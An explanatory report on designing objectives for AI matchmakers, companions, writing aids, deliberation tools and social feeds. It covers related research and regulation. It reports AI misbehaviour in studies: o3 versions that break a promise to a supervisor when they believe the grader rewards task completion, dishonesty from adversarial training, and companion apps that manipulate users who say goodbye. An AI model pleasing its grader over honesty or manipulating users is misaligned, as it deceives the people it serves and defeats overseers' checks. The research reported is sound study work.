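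A go-between that owes loyalty to both people can't treat either one as an adversary. Training an agent to be tough on one side can make it less honest. Li and Shi cite Anthropic's report that training Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and resistance to adversarial agents contributed to dishonesty. Removing that training from the next version restored honesty but made the model easier to scam and worse at negotiating. A designer may do better to separate the roles, with one agent representing each person and a neutral go-between that receives only the facts they have agreed to share, so it has no private information to leak.

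Sometimes confidentiality and honesty conflict. Suppose Ben tells the matchmaker privately that he is married, and asks to meet Ana, who wants a single partner. Telling Ana would break his confidence, but introducing them as though he were single would mislead her. The matchmaker can tell Ben it won't introduce them unless he agrees to disclose his marriage. If he refuses, Ana doesn't need to know that it considered him, and the company can record the reason for withholding the match in case an auditor asks later.

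### When the AI learns to please its grader

Even if the rules are right, training may teach an AI to satisfy whatever checks its compliance rather than to follow the rules. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied this in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In such training, an automated grader scores the model's answers. A model that aims to be honest and one that aims for a high score behave alike as long as the grader rewards honesty, so the researchers changed what the models believed the grader rewarded.

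They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

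| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded completing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had already broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to be dishonest. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its promise. The researchers also tested harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model on average increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users and developers as training went on, though the trend was stronger in some sets than in others.

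The results come from coding tasks and a model without safety training, so they don't show how often a finished matchmaking product would behave this way. But a go-between's grader would have similar gaps in its information. It may have a record of what the AI told Ana and Ben but no evidence of whether Ben was really keen, and Ana can't give feedback on someone she never met. An AI that had learned to score well with the grader could pass every honesty check while misleading people wherever the grader couldn't detect it.

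Developers should therefore keep some checks out of training, such as asking both people six months later whether what they were told was true. If those answers became part of the reward, the AI could learn to influence them too. Developers could also adapt Højmark and colleagues' test by teaching one copy of a matchmaker that its grader rewards dates while members want candour, and another copy that its grader rewards candour while members want dates. If both copies followed the grader, a high score on an honesty test would be little evidence of how the matchmaker treats people when nobody is grading it.

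## Objectives for an AI that takes part in the conversation

A matchmaker can withdraw once two people have met, but other AI systems take part in the conversation. Each kind needs its own objectives because each can fail different people. A companion talks with its user and can harm that user. A writing aid drafts what one person sends to another and can mislead the recipient. A facilitator helps a group discuss or decide something and can obscure the view of a minority.

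### Companions and the goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and adverts, so they gain when people stay longer. Users often say goodbye before they leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found goodbyes in 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of chatbot records, and in more than half of the conversations in some groups of the longest ones.

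In one study, GPT-4o played the user in 200 short conversations on each of six popular apps. It said goodbye after four exchanges, and two people judged whether the app's reply was manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The study's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps, and including Flourish lowers it to 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies said the companion would suffer, or acted out holding the user back. We can't tell from the audit whether the companies wrote these lines, whether training for engagement produced them, or whether the models were imitating melodramatic fiction. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, used none of these tactics,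 which shows that an app can do without them.

The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each chatted for 15 minutes with an AI companion built for the study, said goodbye and received one of six replies.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a calm day | 16 | 0.23 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 | 0.93 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 |
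| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.46 |
| Acts out grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 |
| Says it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 |

People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. In a sample of those who wrote again, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite about it. They had used the chatbot for only 15 minutes, so the experiment is weak evidence of how someone who has confided in a companion for a year would react.

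In a later experiment, manipulative goodbyes made people more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others, especially when the language was needy or coercive. This may not discourage companies from using them, because the tactic that kept people longest, promising one more thing, is neither needy nor coercive. A company that tested all five tactics could settle on the one that users resent least.

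If a company rewards its AI for messages, the AI gets about sixteen times as much reward after a user says goodbye by replying "one more thing" as by replying with a kind farewell. The company can remove this incentive by not counting messages after the first goodbye. The AI could still learn to delay the goodbye, for instance by leaving stories unfinished, so a companion AI also needs an objective that depends on the user's life outside the app.

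### Whether companions replace other people

AI companions make people feel less lonely in the short run. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which talking to one helped more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as much as talking to a stranger. In another study, daily texting with an AI reduced loneliness less than daily texting with a randomly chosen person, although the human pairs had first met face to face.

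Effects over several weeks are less clear. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. By the end, people were slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes.

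People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how each person had started. But people chose how long they talked, and someone having a bad month may have talked to ChatGPT more because of it. At equal usage, people assigned to either voice were a little less lonely and dependent than people assigned to text, though this advantage faded among heavy users. This comparison is weaker than the random assignment suggests, because voice itself made people talk for longer (up to 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text), and adjusting for something the treatment changed can distort the estimate.

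*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) reports a trial that instead took AI away from 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, blocking more than thirty AI assistants for either one day or two weeks. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, and met more people in person. They did not report a better mood, and their working hours did not change.

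About 84% of these people used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3% of the topics in their conversations. Some said that without AI they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues the questions they would have put to ChatGPT. An assistant that answers every question well can therefore remove small reasons to talk to someone, even if its designers never thought of it as social.

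Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. This estimate is less reliable because 76% of the two-week group answered the last survey, compared with 66% of the one-day group. Participants also knew which group they were in, and all of them had been willing to give up AI for $40 a week.

Evidence on companion apps is mostly correlational. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being through reduced contact with people. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) summarises earlier research finding that companions help isolated people feel heard, but that heavy, dependent use can crowd out human contact, especially for people with little support. The people who benefit are partly the same people who are at risk, so offering companions only to lonely people wouldn't solve the problem. Design may matter, since a six-week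 study of college students found that a wellness-oriented companion improved their well-being compared with students who didn't get the app.

Current evidence suggests that AI companions ease loneliness for a while, but there is more reason to suspect that heavy use replaces human relationships than that it supports them. A trial could settle this by randomly giving users of one app either its usual companion or one trained to encourage contact with other people, then counting how often they saw friends over the following months.

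### Writing aids between people

A writing aid also affects the person receiving the messages, who never chose to use it. *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Jess Hohenstein and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in which pairs of people chatted in an app that could offer them short suggested replies. The suggestions made conversations faster and more positive, and people felt closer to partners who used them and rated those partners as more cooperative. But people who suspected their partner of using suggestions rated that partner lower.

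Suppose a suggestion makes the recipient feel 2 points warmer towards the sender, and suspicion costs 6 points. The average effect is

effect on warmth = 2 − 6 × (share of recipients who suspect AI)

The aid helps on average as long as fewer than a third of recipients suspect it is being used. A company that maximised warmth would therefore want its suggestions to be hard to detect.

Later in 2023, Lisa Argyle and colleagues tried a narrower kind of help in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*. While people with opposing views on gun control chatted, a language model suggested ways to rephrase their messages so that the other person would feel understood. The conversations went better and people became more willing to give their opponents a fair hearing, but their views on guns didn't shift. This is a better example for designers to follow, because the suggestions improved how people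 worded their messages without changing what they were arguing.

Some newer evidence on what people lose by relying on AI comes from the trial by Zhao and colleagues. About 9% of the people who described their two weeks without AI mentioned feeling more present or genuine in conversation, though they were not describing writing aids in particular.

The easiest objective for a writing aid is the share of suggestions that senders accept, but this is another measure of engagement. It leaves out the recipient, and it counts a message as a success even if the sender regrets it an hour later. A better objective would combine answers collected later from both people about whether the sender still stands by the message and whether the recipient felt that it came from the sender.

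### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI mediator takes its name from Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public debate. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in 2024 in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It works with small groups, one question at a time:

1. Each member privately writes an opinion.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts several candidate statements for the group.
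3. A second model predicts, from what each member wrote, how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects a statement.
5. Members read it and write critiques.
6. The first model drafts revisions that take account of the critiques, and the system ranks and selects again.

The voting rule compares the candidates two at a time. Suppose the second model predicts these rankings for a group of five.

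| Members | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben | A | B | C |
| Cleo, Dan | C | B | A |
| Eva | B | A | C |

Statement B beats both A and C by three votes to two, so the system picks B even though only one person ranked it first. If Eva preferred A, A would win both of its contests by three to two, even though Cleo and Dan ranked it last. Unlike a bridging score, this rule lets a bare majority win, so protection for the minority has to come from the drafting and the critiques.

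In the experiments, which involved more than 5,000 people in the UK, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time, a modest lead over an even split. The human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals. Successful statements included dissenting views as well as the majority's, and groups were less divided afterwards.

Critics object to agreement as an objective. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas never thought deliberation should aim at consensus, so a machine that maximises agreement may work against the free exchange he cared about. Palomo Hernández adds that the choices of target, training data and voting rule each build in a view of what deliberation is for. Oleart and Palomo Hernández also warn that treating disagreement as a technical problem removes its political character.

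Predicted approval, like other proxies, can also be high for the wrong reasons. A statement can win by being vague, since few people will object to "the policy should be fair". *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the system doesn't inform participants and assumes they already know the subject. A group that shares a false belief could agree on a well-written statement of it.

The developers' follow-up, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), partly answers Volpe by widening what counts as common ground. A statement could record what the group agrees and disagrees on, and leave the disagreements for a vote or negotiation. To reward such statements, a designer would ask members whether the statement describes their disagreement fairly, not whether they endorse it.

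*Habermolt* (2026) addresses another limit, that people still have to read, write and come back. It gives each person an AI representative that deliberates for them, much as delegate agents in dating would talk for their users. This lets far more people take part, but someone who sends a representative doesn't hear the other side. If the aim is to make the group less divided, and not just to produce a statement, using representatives may remove the step that achieves it.

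### What OpenAI and Anthropic say about reliance

Many companions and writing aids run on general models, so the rules that AI companies write for those models matter. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report, GPT should now encourage users' involvement with the people around them, as far as this fits the users' goals, and should not become a substitute for relationships. A passage of the Spec quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) also warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". In the Spec's example, which applies to writing aids, a user might later regret an angry email, so GPT can raise that possibility but should leave the decision to the user.

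Anthropic reaches a similar position for its model Claude by different reasoning. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, and says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. Claude may give emotional support, but should also help the person find other sources of support. Elsewhere, Anthropic says Claude should avoid "fostering excessive engagement", and it names the business incentives of AI developers as one reason an AI might exploit people's emotions.

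The two companies differ more in method than in aim. OpenAI mostly writes rules for behavior, while Anthropic tries to describe a character. Mowshowitz thinks this contrast has widened. OpenAI also leaves more to users and developers. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the rules are defaults they can change. If the line about relationships is one of these defaults, the developer of a companion app built on GPT could switch it off. OpenAI does not leave manipulation to developers in this way. Its *Model Spec* (2025) already listed manipulation among the uses the company will not allow, and Mowshowitz found those red lines unchanged.

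These documents describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Both companies have begun to measure the gap. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced tests for emotional reliance, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) described a suite for checking models against the whole Spec. Anthropic rates real conversations for attachment, reliance and dependency. According to The Decoder, it found emotional attachment in about one in 1,200 conversations and dependency in one in 2,500. These rates don't measure how many people are affected, since one dependent user may account for hundreds of conversations. Tests of a model's replies also don't measure whether its users see their friends less.

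### Measures a reviewer could ask for

| Role | Measure | Problem it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Companion | Share of goodbyes that meet a plea or a hook | Manipulation at the exit |
| Companion | Time with other people and loneliness, after three months | Replacement of human ties |
| Writing aid | Recipients' private answers on whether messages felt sincere | Warmth gained by concealment |
| Facilitator | Speaking time of the quietest member | Domination by a few |
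| Facilitator | Approval among those who disagreed at the start | A majority view presented as consensus |

The first measure is easy to collect, even for an outsider, who can repeat the audit by De Freitas and colleagues. The second needs a randomly chosen group that keeps the old version. Without one, a company could truthfully advertise that users of its new companion see their friends more than before, even if they would have seen them more often with the old version. Judging each person by change rather than level also avoids penalising an app for attracting isolated users. The reviewer should look separately at the most isolated and most dependent users, because language models trained on ratings can learn to treat a few susceptible users differently from everyone else.

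For speaking time, a simple figure is

balance = quietest member's share of the time ÷ equal share

If one member of a group of five talks for 26 minutes and the others for 6 minutes each, the quietest has 12% of the time against an equal share of 20%, so the balance is 0.6. A facilitator trained to raise this number might press people to speak when they have nothing to add, so the balance works better as a guardrail, alongside a private question about whether each person got to say what they wanted. In written systems such as the Habermas Machine, everyone has the same chance to contribute, so the last measure in the table matters more. If four of five members approve a final statement, its approval is 80% whether the fifth was the only person who disagreed at the start or one of three, two of whom now approve.

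## Keeping the objective in place under commercial and legal pressure

An AI system can pass every test at launch and be optimizing for something else a year later, even though no one decided to change its objective. Engineers adjust ranking formulas all the time, and managers judge each adjustment partly by this quarter's revenue. Meta earned $59.36 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). If a change to the feed cut engagement by 1% and advertising revenue fell in proportion, the company would lose nearly $600 million in a quarter. The team proposing the change could offer only a survey result to justify that loss, and the result might take a year to arrive.

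Even a team that cares equally about engagement and the outcomes it surveys will drift towards making most of its decisions on engagement, because two-week tests give it 26 engagement readings a year and a six-monthly survey gives it two. In 2018 Zuckerberg told investors and users to expect less time on Facebook. Constantin (2026), in *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, points out that by 2026 Meta was describing the extra time people spent on Instagram because of its AI as a success.

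Authors adapt as well, by copying the posts they see doing well, even though they can't see the survey answers behind a ranking model. Suppose a model predicts that 60% of readers will call the top-ranked posts worth their time, and 58% do. A year later it predicts 70% but only 55% do, so the feed has got worse while its score has gone up. Fresh survey answers, like those Meta collects daily for Reels, reveal the gap, and retraining the model narrows it until authors adapt again.

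### A monitoring routine

The best protection is to leave a random holdback group, perhaps 1% of users, on the old ranking for years and compare everyone else with it. This catches slow effects and small losses that add up over many launches.

But both groups read posts by the same people, so the comparison can miss the harm if a new formula leads people to write angrier posts. The company therefore also needs to ask users the same survey questions at regular intervals and compare the answers with those from earlier years.

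The surveys should include people who have left the platform. Suppose 80 users rate it 7 out of 10 and 20 rate it 2, for an average of 6. If those 20 quit and only current users are surveyed, the average rises to 7, though nobody is happier.

A named person should also be responsible for the guardrails, with a salary that doesn't depend on engagement and the authority to stop a launch based on the results. Facebook's integrity staff had no such authority, so their proposals failed when Zuckerberg refused to accept a loss in MSI. The person responsible should also keep a record of decisions. Meta's August 2026 settlement with US states, described below, is a useful model. It requires Meta to interrupt teenagers' sessions with pauses and to keep those pauses effective. Meta is presumed to have met the second duty only if it has assessed the pauses, considered changes, and either made the changes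 or written down why not.

Finally, the company should decide before any test how much engagement it will give up for a better outcome. Once the results are in, a team can always find a trade-off that justifies the launch it wanted. Suppose the company values a one-percentage-point increase in the share of users who have a good conversation each week as much as a 2% increase in engagement. It also requires that share to stay at least 1.5 points higher with the new feed than in the old-ranking group. The new feed is now 2 points ahead, and the company is considering three changes separately.

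| Change | Engagement | Good conversations | Net value | Lead afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.5% | +1.0 point | +0.5 | 3.0 | Launch |
| B | +0.5% | −0.4 points | −0.3 | 1.6 | Reject: the gain is too small |
| C | +3.0% | −1.0 point | +1.0 | 1.0 | Reject: the lead is too small |

A rule based only on the exchange rate would allow change C and others like it, until the feed was no better than the old one. The company can revise the rate once a year, but not while a result is waiting for a decision.

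### Who pays

A rule like this is easier to keep when breaking it brings in less money. It is hardest to keep on a large feed funded by advertising, because more scrolling means more ad slots to sell. Front Porch Forum, a network of neighbourhood message boards in Vermont, also relies largely on advertising, but it sells local businesses space alongside an emailed digest of neighbours' posts, which moderators read before they go out. The digest ends after a few minutes' reading, and a plumber who advertises in it wants to reach the households in town, not to keep them reading. The company therefore gains little by getting members to spend longer on the digest.

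Surveys of the forum's members are weaker evidence that it improves local life, because they leave out people who tried it and quit. Introducing the forum in some randomly chosen towns before others would be a better test. Paying people to read posts also limits how far this approach can spread at a reasonable cost.

A company that sells subscriptions depends on people renewing. Renewals reflect what users value better than clicks do, but the company can still profit from a feed that people find hard to leave or a matchmaking service that keeps them searching. Subscriptions also compete with free versions, and almost none of Meta's European users pay for the version without adverts.

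Public funding, which IPPR favours, removes the need to sell attention, but a public network would have to defend its budget every few years, and its number of users would be the easiest figure to quote. Member funding, through donations or a cooperative, makes managers answer to users. But the members who pay are likely to be the people the service already suits, so a hospitality site run by its members could still neglect travellers who never found a host. Any of these arrangements could fund a good objective, but someone would still have to choose that objective and check it.

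### Letting users choose

If companies can't be trusted to keep a good objective, users could pick their own. Instagram's "Your Algorithm" lets people see and edit a list of topics that the system has inferred from their activity. Instagram began testing it on Reels in October 2025, added the Explore page in April 2026 and extended it to the main feed in June (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*).

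The tool lets users correct the system's guesses about their interests, but it doesn't change the system's objective. Someone can ask for more football and less celebrity news, and Instagram can then look for the football clips that will keep them watching longest. Bluesky's custom feeds let users choose between objectives, because each feed can have its own. But someone has to build and maintain each feed, and that person can also optimize for popularity.

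Few people are likely to use either, since only 1% or 2% of users ever adjust a recommender's controls. A reviewer should ask both companies what share of users still have a non-default setting after three months, which is much more informative than the number who have ever opened the menu.

### Australia's feed choice

Australia is trying to raise that share by requiring platforms to ask users which feed they want. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026) reports that Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026, by 97 votes to 43 in the House of Representatives and 36 to 23 in the Senate. Under the government's "My Feed, My Way" plan, platforms must notify new and existing users and let them choose between personalised recommendations and a default feed of posts from the friends and creators they follow.

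No platform has to do this yet. The Act lets the communications minister write the rules, and the wider duty of care begins after a 12-month transition, according to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026). The opposition has promised to repeal the law if it wins the 2028 election. The maximum fine for breaching the duty is A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Five percent of Meta's 2025 revenue is about US$10 billion.

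The government's description of the alternative feed specifies whose posts appear but not their order, although some reports call the feed chronological. Unless the minister's rules require otherwise, a platform could rank friends' posts by predicted engagement and still comply. Users who chose the alternative would then stop seeing strangers' videos, but their feed would still be optimized for engagement.

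Most experts would have preferred a law that made the algorithmic feed opt-in, according to *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (Pearlman, 2026). *Social media laws* (Rintoul) reports that the minister, Anika Wells, rejected that in favour of a pop-up. Much will therefore depend on the pop-up's wording and how often it appears.

### Mosseri's warning

Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, told Australian journalists in September 2026 that when people switch to a chronological feed, engagement can fall by as much as 50% and their satisfaction drops sharply. He said such a feed fills up with posts from companies, brands and publishers, and warned that creators would lose reach (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram Chief warns against eliminating algorithms*).

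The figure for engagement is plausible, since Twitter users on a chronological feed saw 38% fewer posts a day, but it applies only to people who switch. If 1% of Instagram users switched and their engagement halved, total engagement would fall by 0.5%. If 35% switched, as when Instagram hid like counts by default, it would fall by 17.5%. Both figures assume that the people who switch used Instagram as much as everyone else. The difference gives Instagram a strong reason to prefer a control that people have to look for.

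Constantin replies that the law's supporters want people to spend less time on the platform, so Mosseri's objection describes their goal. That is a fair answer on engagement but not on satisfaction, because if people like the feed less, that counts against it. Instagram could settle the matter by publishing the test, including how long it ran. The length matters because users who had just lost the videos they were used to might feel differently after three months. In the seven-week experiment on X, switching the algorithm off did not significantly change people's well-being.

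Mosseri is right about the brands. Suppose someone follows 50 friends who each post once a week and 10 brands that each post five times a day. Friends write about 7 of the 57 posts that arrive each day, or 12.5%. Constantin notes that professional accounts learned to post this much because of Instagram's ranking, and they won't stop just because one user has switched the ranking off. Showing at most one post a day from each account would raise the friends' share to 42%. A chronological feed also rewards frequent posting, so a designer who wants people to hear from their friends has to build that goal into the feed.

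### Europe's rules

The European Union already gives users of the largest platforms a right to a feed that isn't based on profiling them. The Next Web's *Australia will make platforms prompt users to switch off algorithmic feeds* points out that EU law, unlike the Australian plan, doesn't require platforms to keep reminding users of this option.

A feed without personalisation can still optimise for engagement. TikTok announced in 2023 that its European feeds without personalisation would show popular local and global videos, according to The Rundown AI's *Australia wants users to choose whether their default feed is personalized*. In those feeds, TikTok no longer predicts what each person will watch, but it still shows what many people watched. Ranking by popularity can also hide most creators, as it did in Morini and colleagues' simulation.

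The European Commission has also turned to addictive design, issuing preliminary findings in July 2026 that named infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications. These are allegations that a company can answer before any final decision. Even a final ban on all three would restrict how a platform holds people's attention but would not give its ranking system a different objective.

### American laws, verdicts and the Meta settlement

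New York and California passed laws in 2024 that bar platforms from using minors' personal data to personalize their feeds without a parent's consent. In September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block most of California's law. Like the European right, these laws take away a method of ranking and let the platform choose its replacement.

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google were negligent in designing features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, and had failed to warn users of the risks. It awarded $6 million, Scientific American reports. It would take about a hundred such awards to match the revenue Meta has at stake in 1% of one quarter's engagement. But New Mexico won a much larger award from Meta at trial the same year, $942 million, according to TechSpot.

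Meta settled with most of the other states in August, after their trial had begun, without admitting liability. The court's judgment requires it to pay up to $17.2 billion over about ten years. That is roughly $1.7 billion a year, or less than 1% of the $201 billion in revenue that Newsday (2026) gives for 2025.

The changes to the product may matter more. By default, teenagers will get two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, with no access between midnight and 6 a.m. By late December 2026, Meta must offer them a chronological feed of accounts they follow. It must repeat the offer every 90 days unless they turn the reminders off, and it can't preselect an answer. According to PPC Land's account of the terms, the judgment specifies the order of posts, which Australia's plan does not. That prevents Meta from ranking friends' posts by engagement, but seems to leave little room for limiting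 brands that post all day.

For teenagers who keep the usual feed, Meta can keep maximising engagement within the two hours. The Center for Digital Democracy, a campaign group, makes a similar complaint in *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026), arguing that the business is designed to hold young people's attention. One exception favours connection, as time spent messaging doesn't count towards the limit. Teenagers can still talk to friends after the videos stop, though Meta may not suggest it at that point.

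The settlement also addresses the pressure from rivals. If Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept equivalent rules, the limit tightens to one hour per app and Meta may have to pay about $5 billion that it could otherwise keep. Meta has still publicly urged competitors to join. One likely reason is that teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram can open TikTok, so a company that sets limits alone loses users' time without necessarily making them better off.

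Lawsuits can also discourage the monitoring that a good objective needs. The states relied heavily on Meta's internal research to show that it understood the risks to minors, according to EPIC, a US privacy group. A company's lawyers might conclude that it is safer not to do such research. Rules that require companies to investigate can counter this. The settlement gives an independent auditor broad access to Meta's information and the right to talk to the states' attorneys general, according to WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*. Australia's Act requires written risk assessments every year, according to Smalley's *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (2026). The *Digital Duty of Care summary of consultation outcomes* (2026), from Australia's Department of Infrastructure, reports that safety advocates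 and experts also asked for transparency about the metrics that drive algorithms during the government's consultation. A regulator with those metrics could at least see when a company changed its objective.
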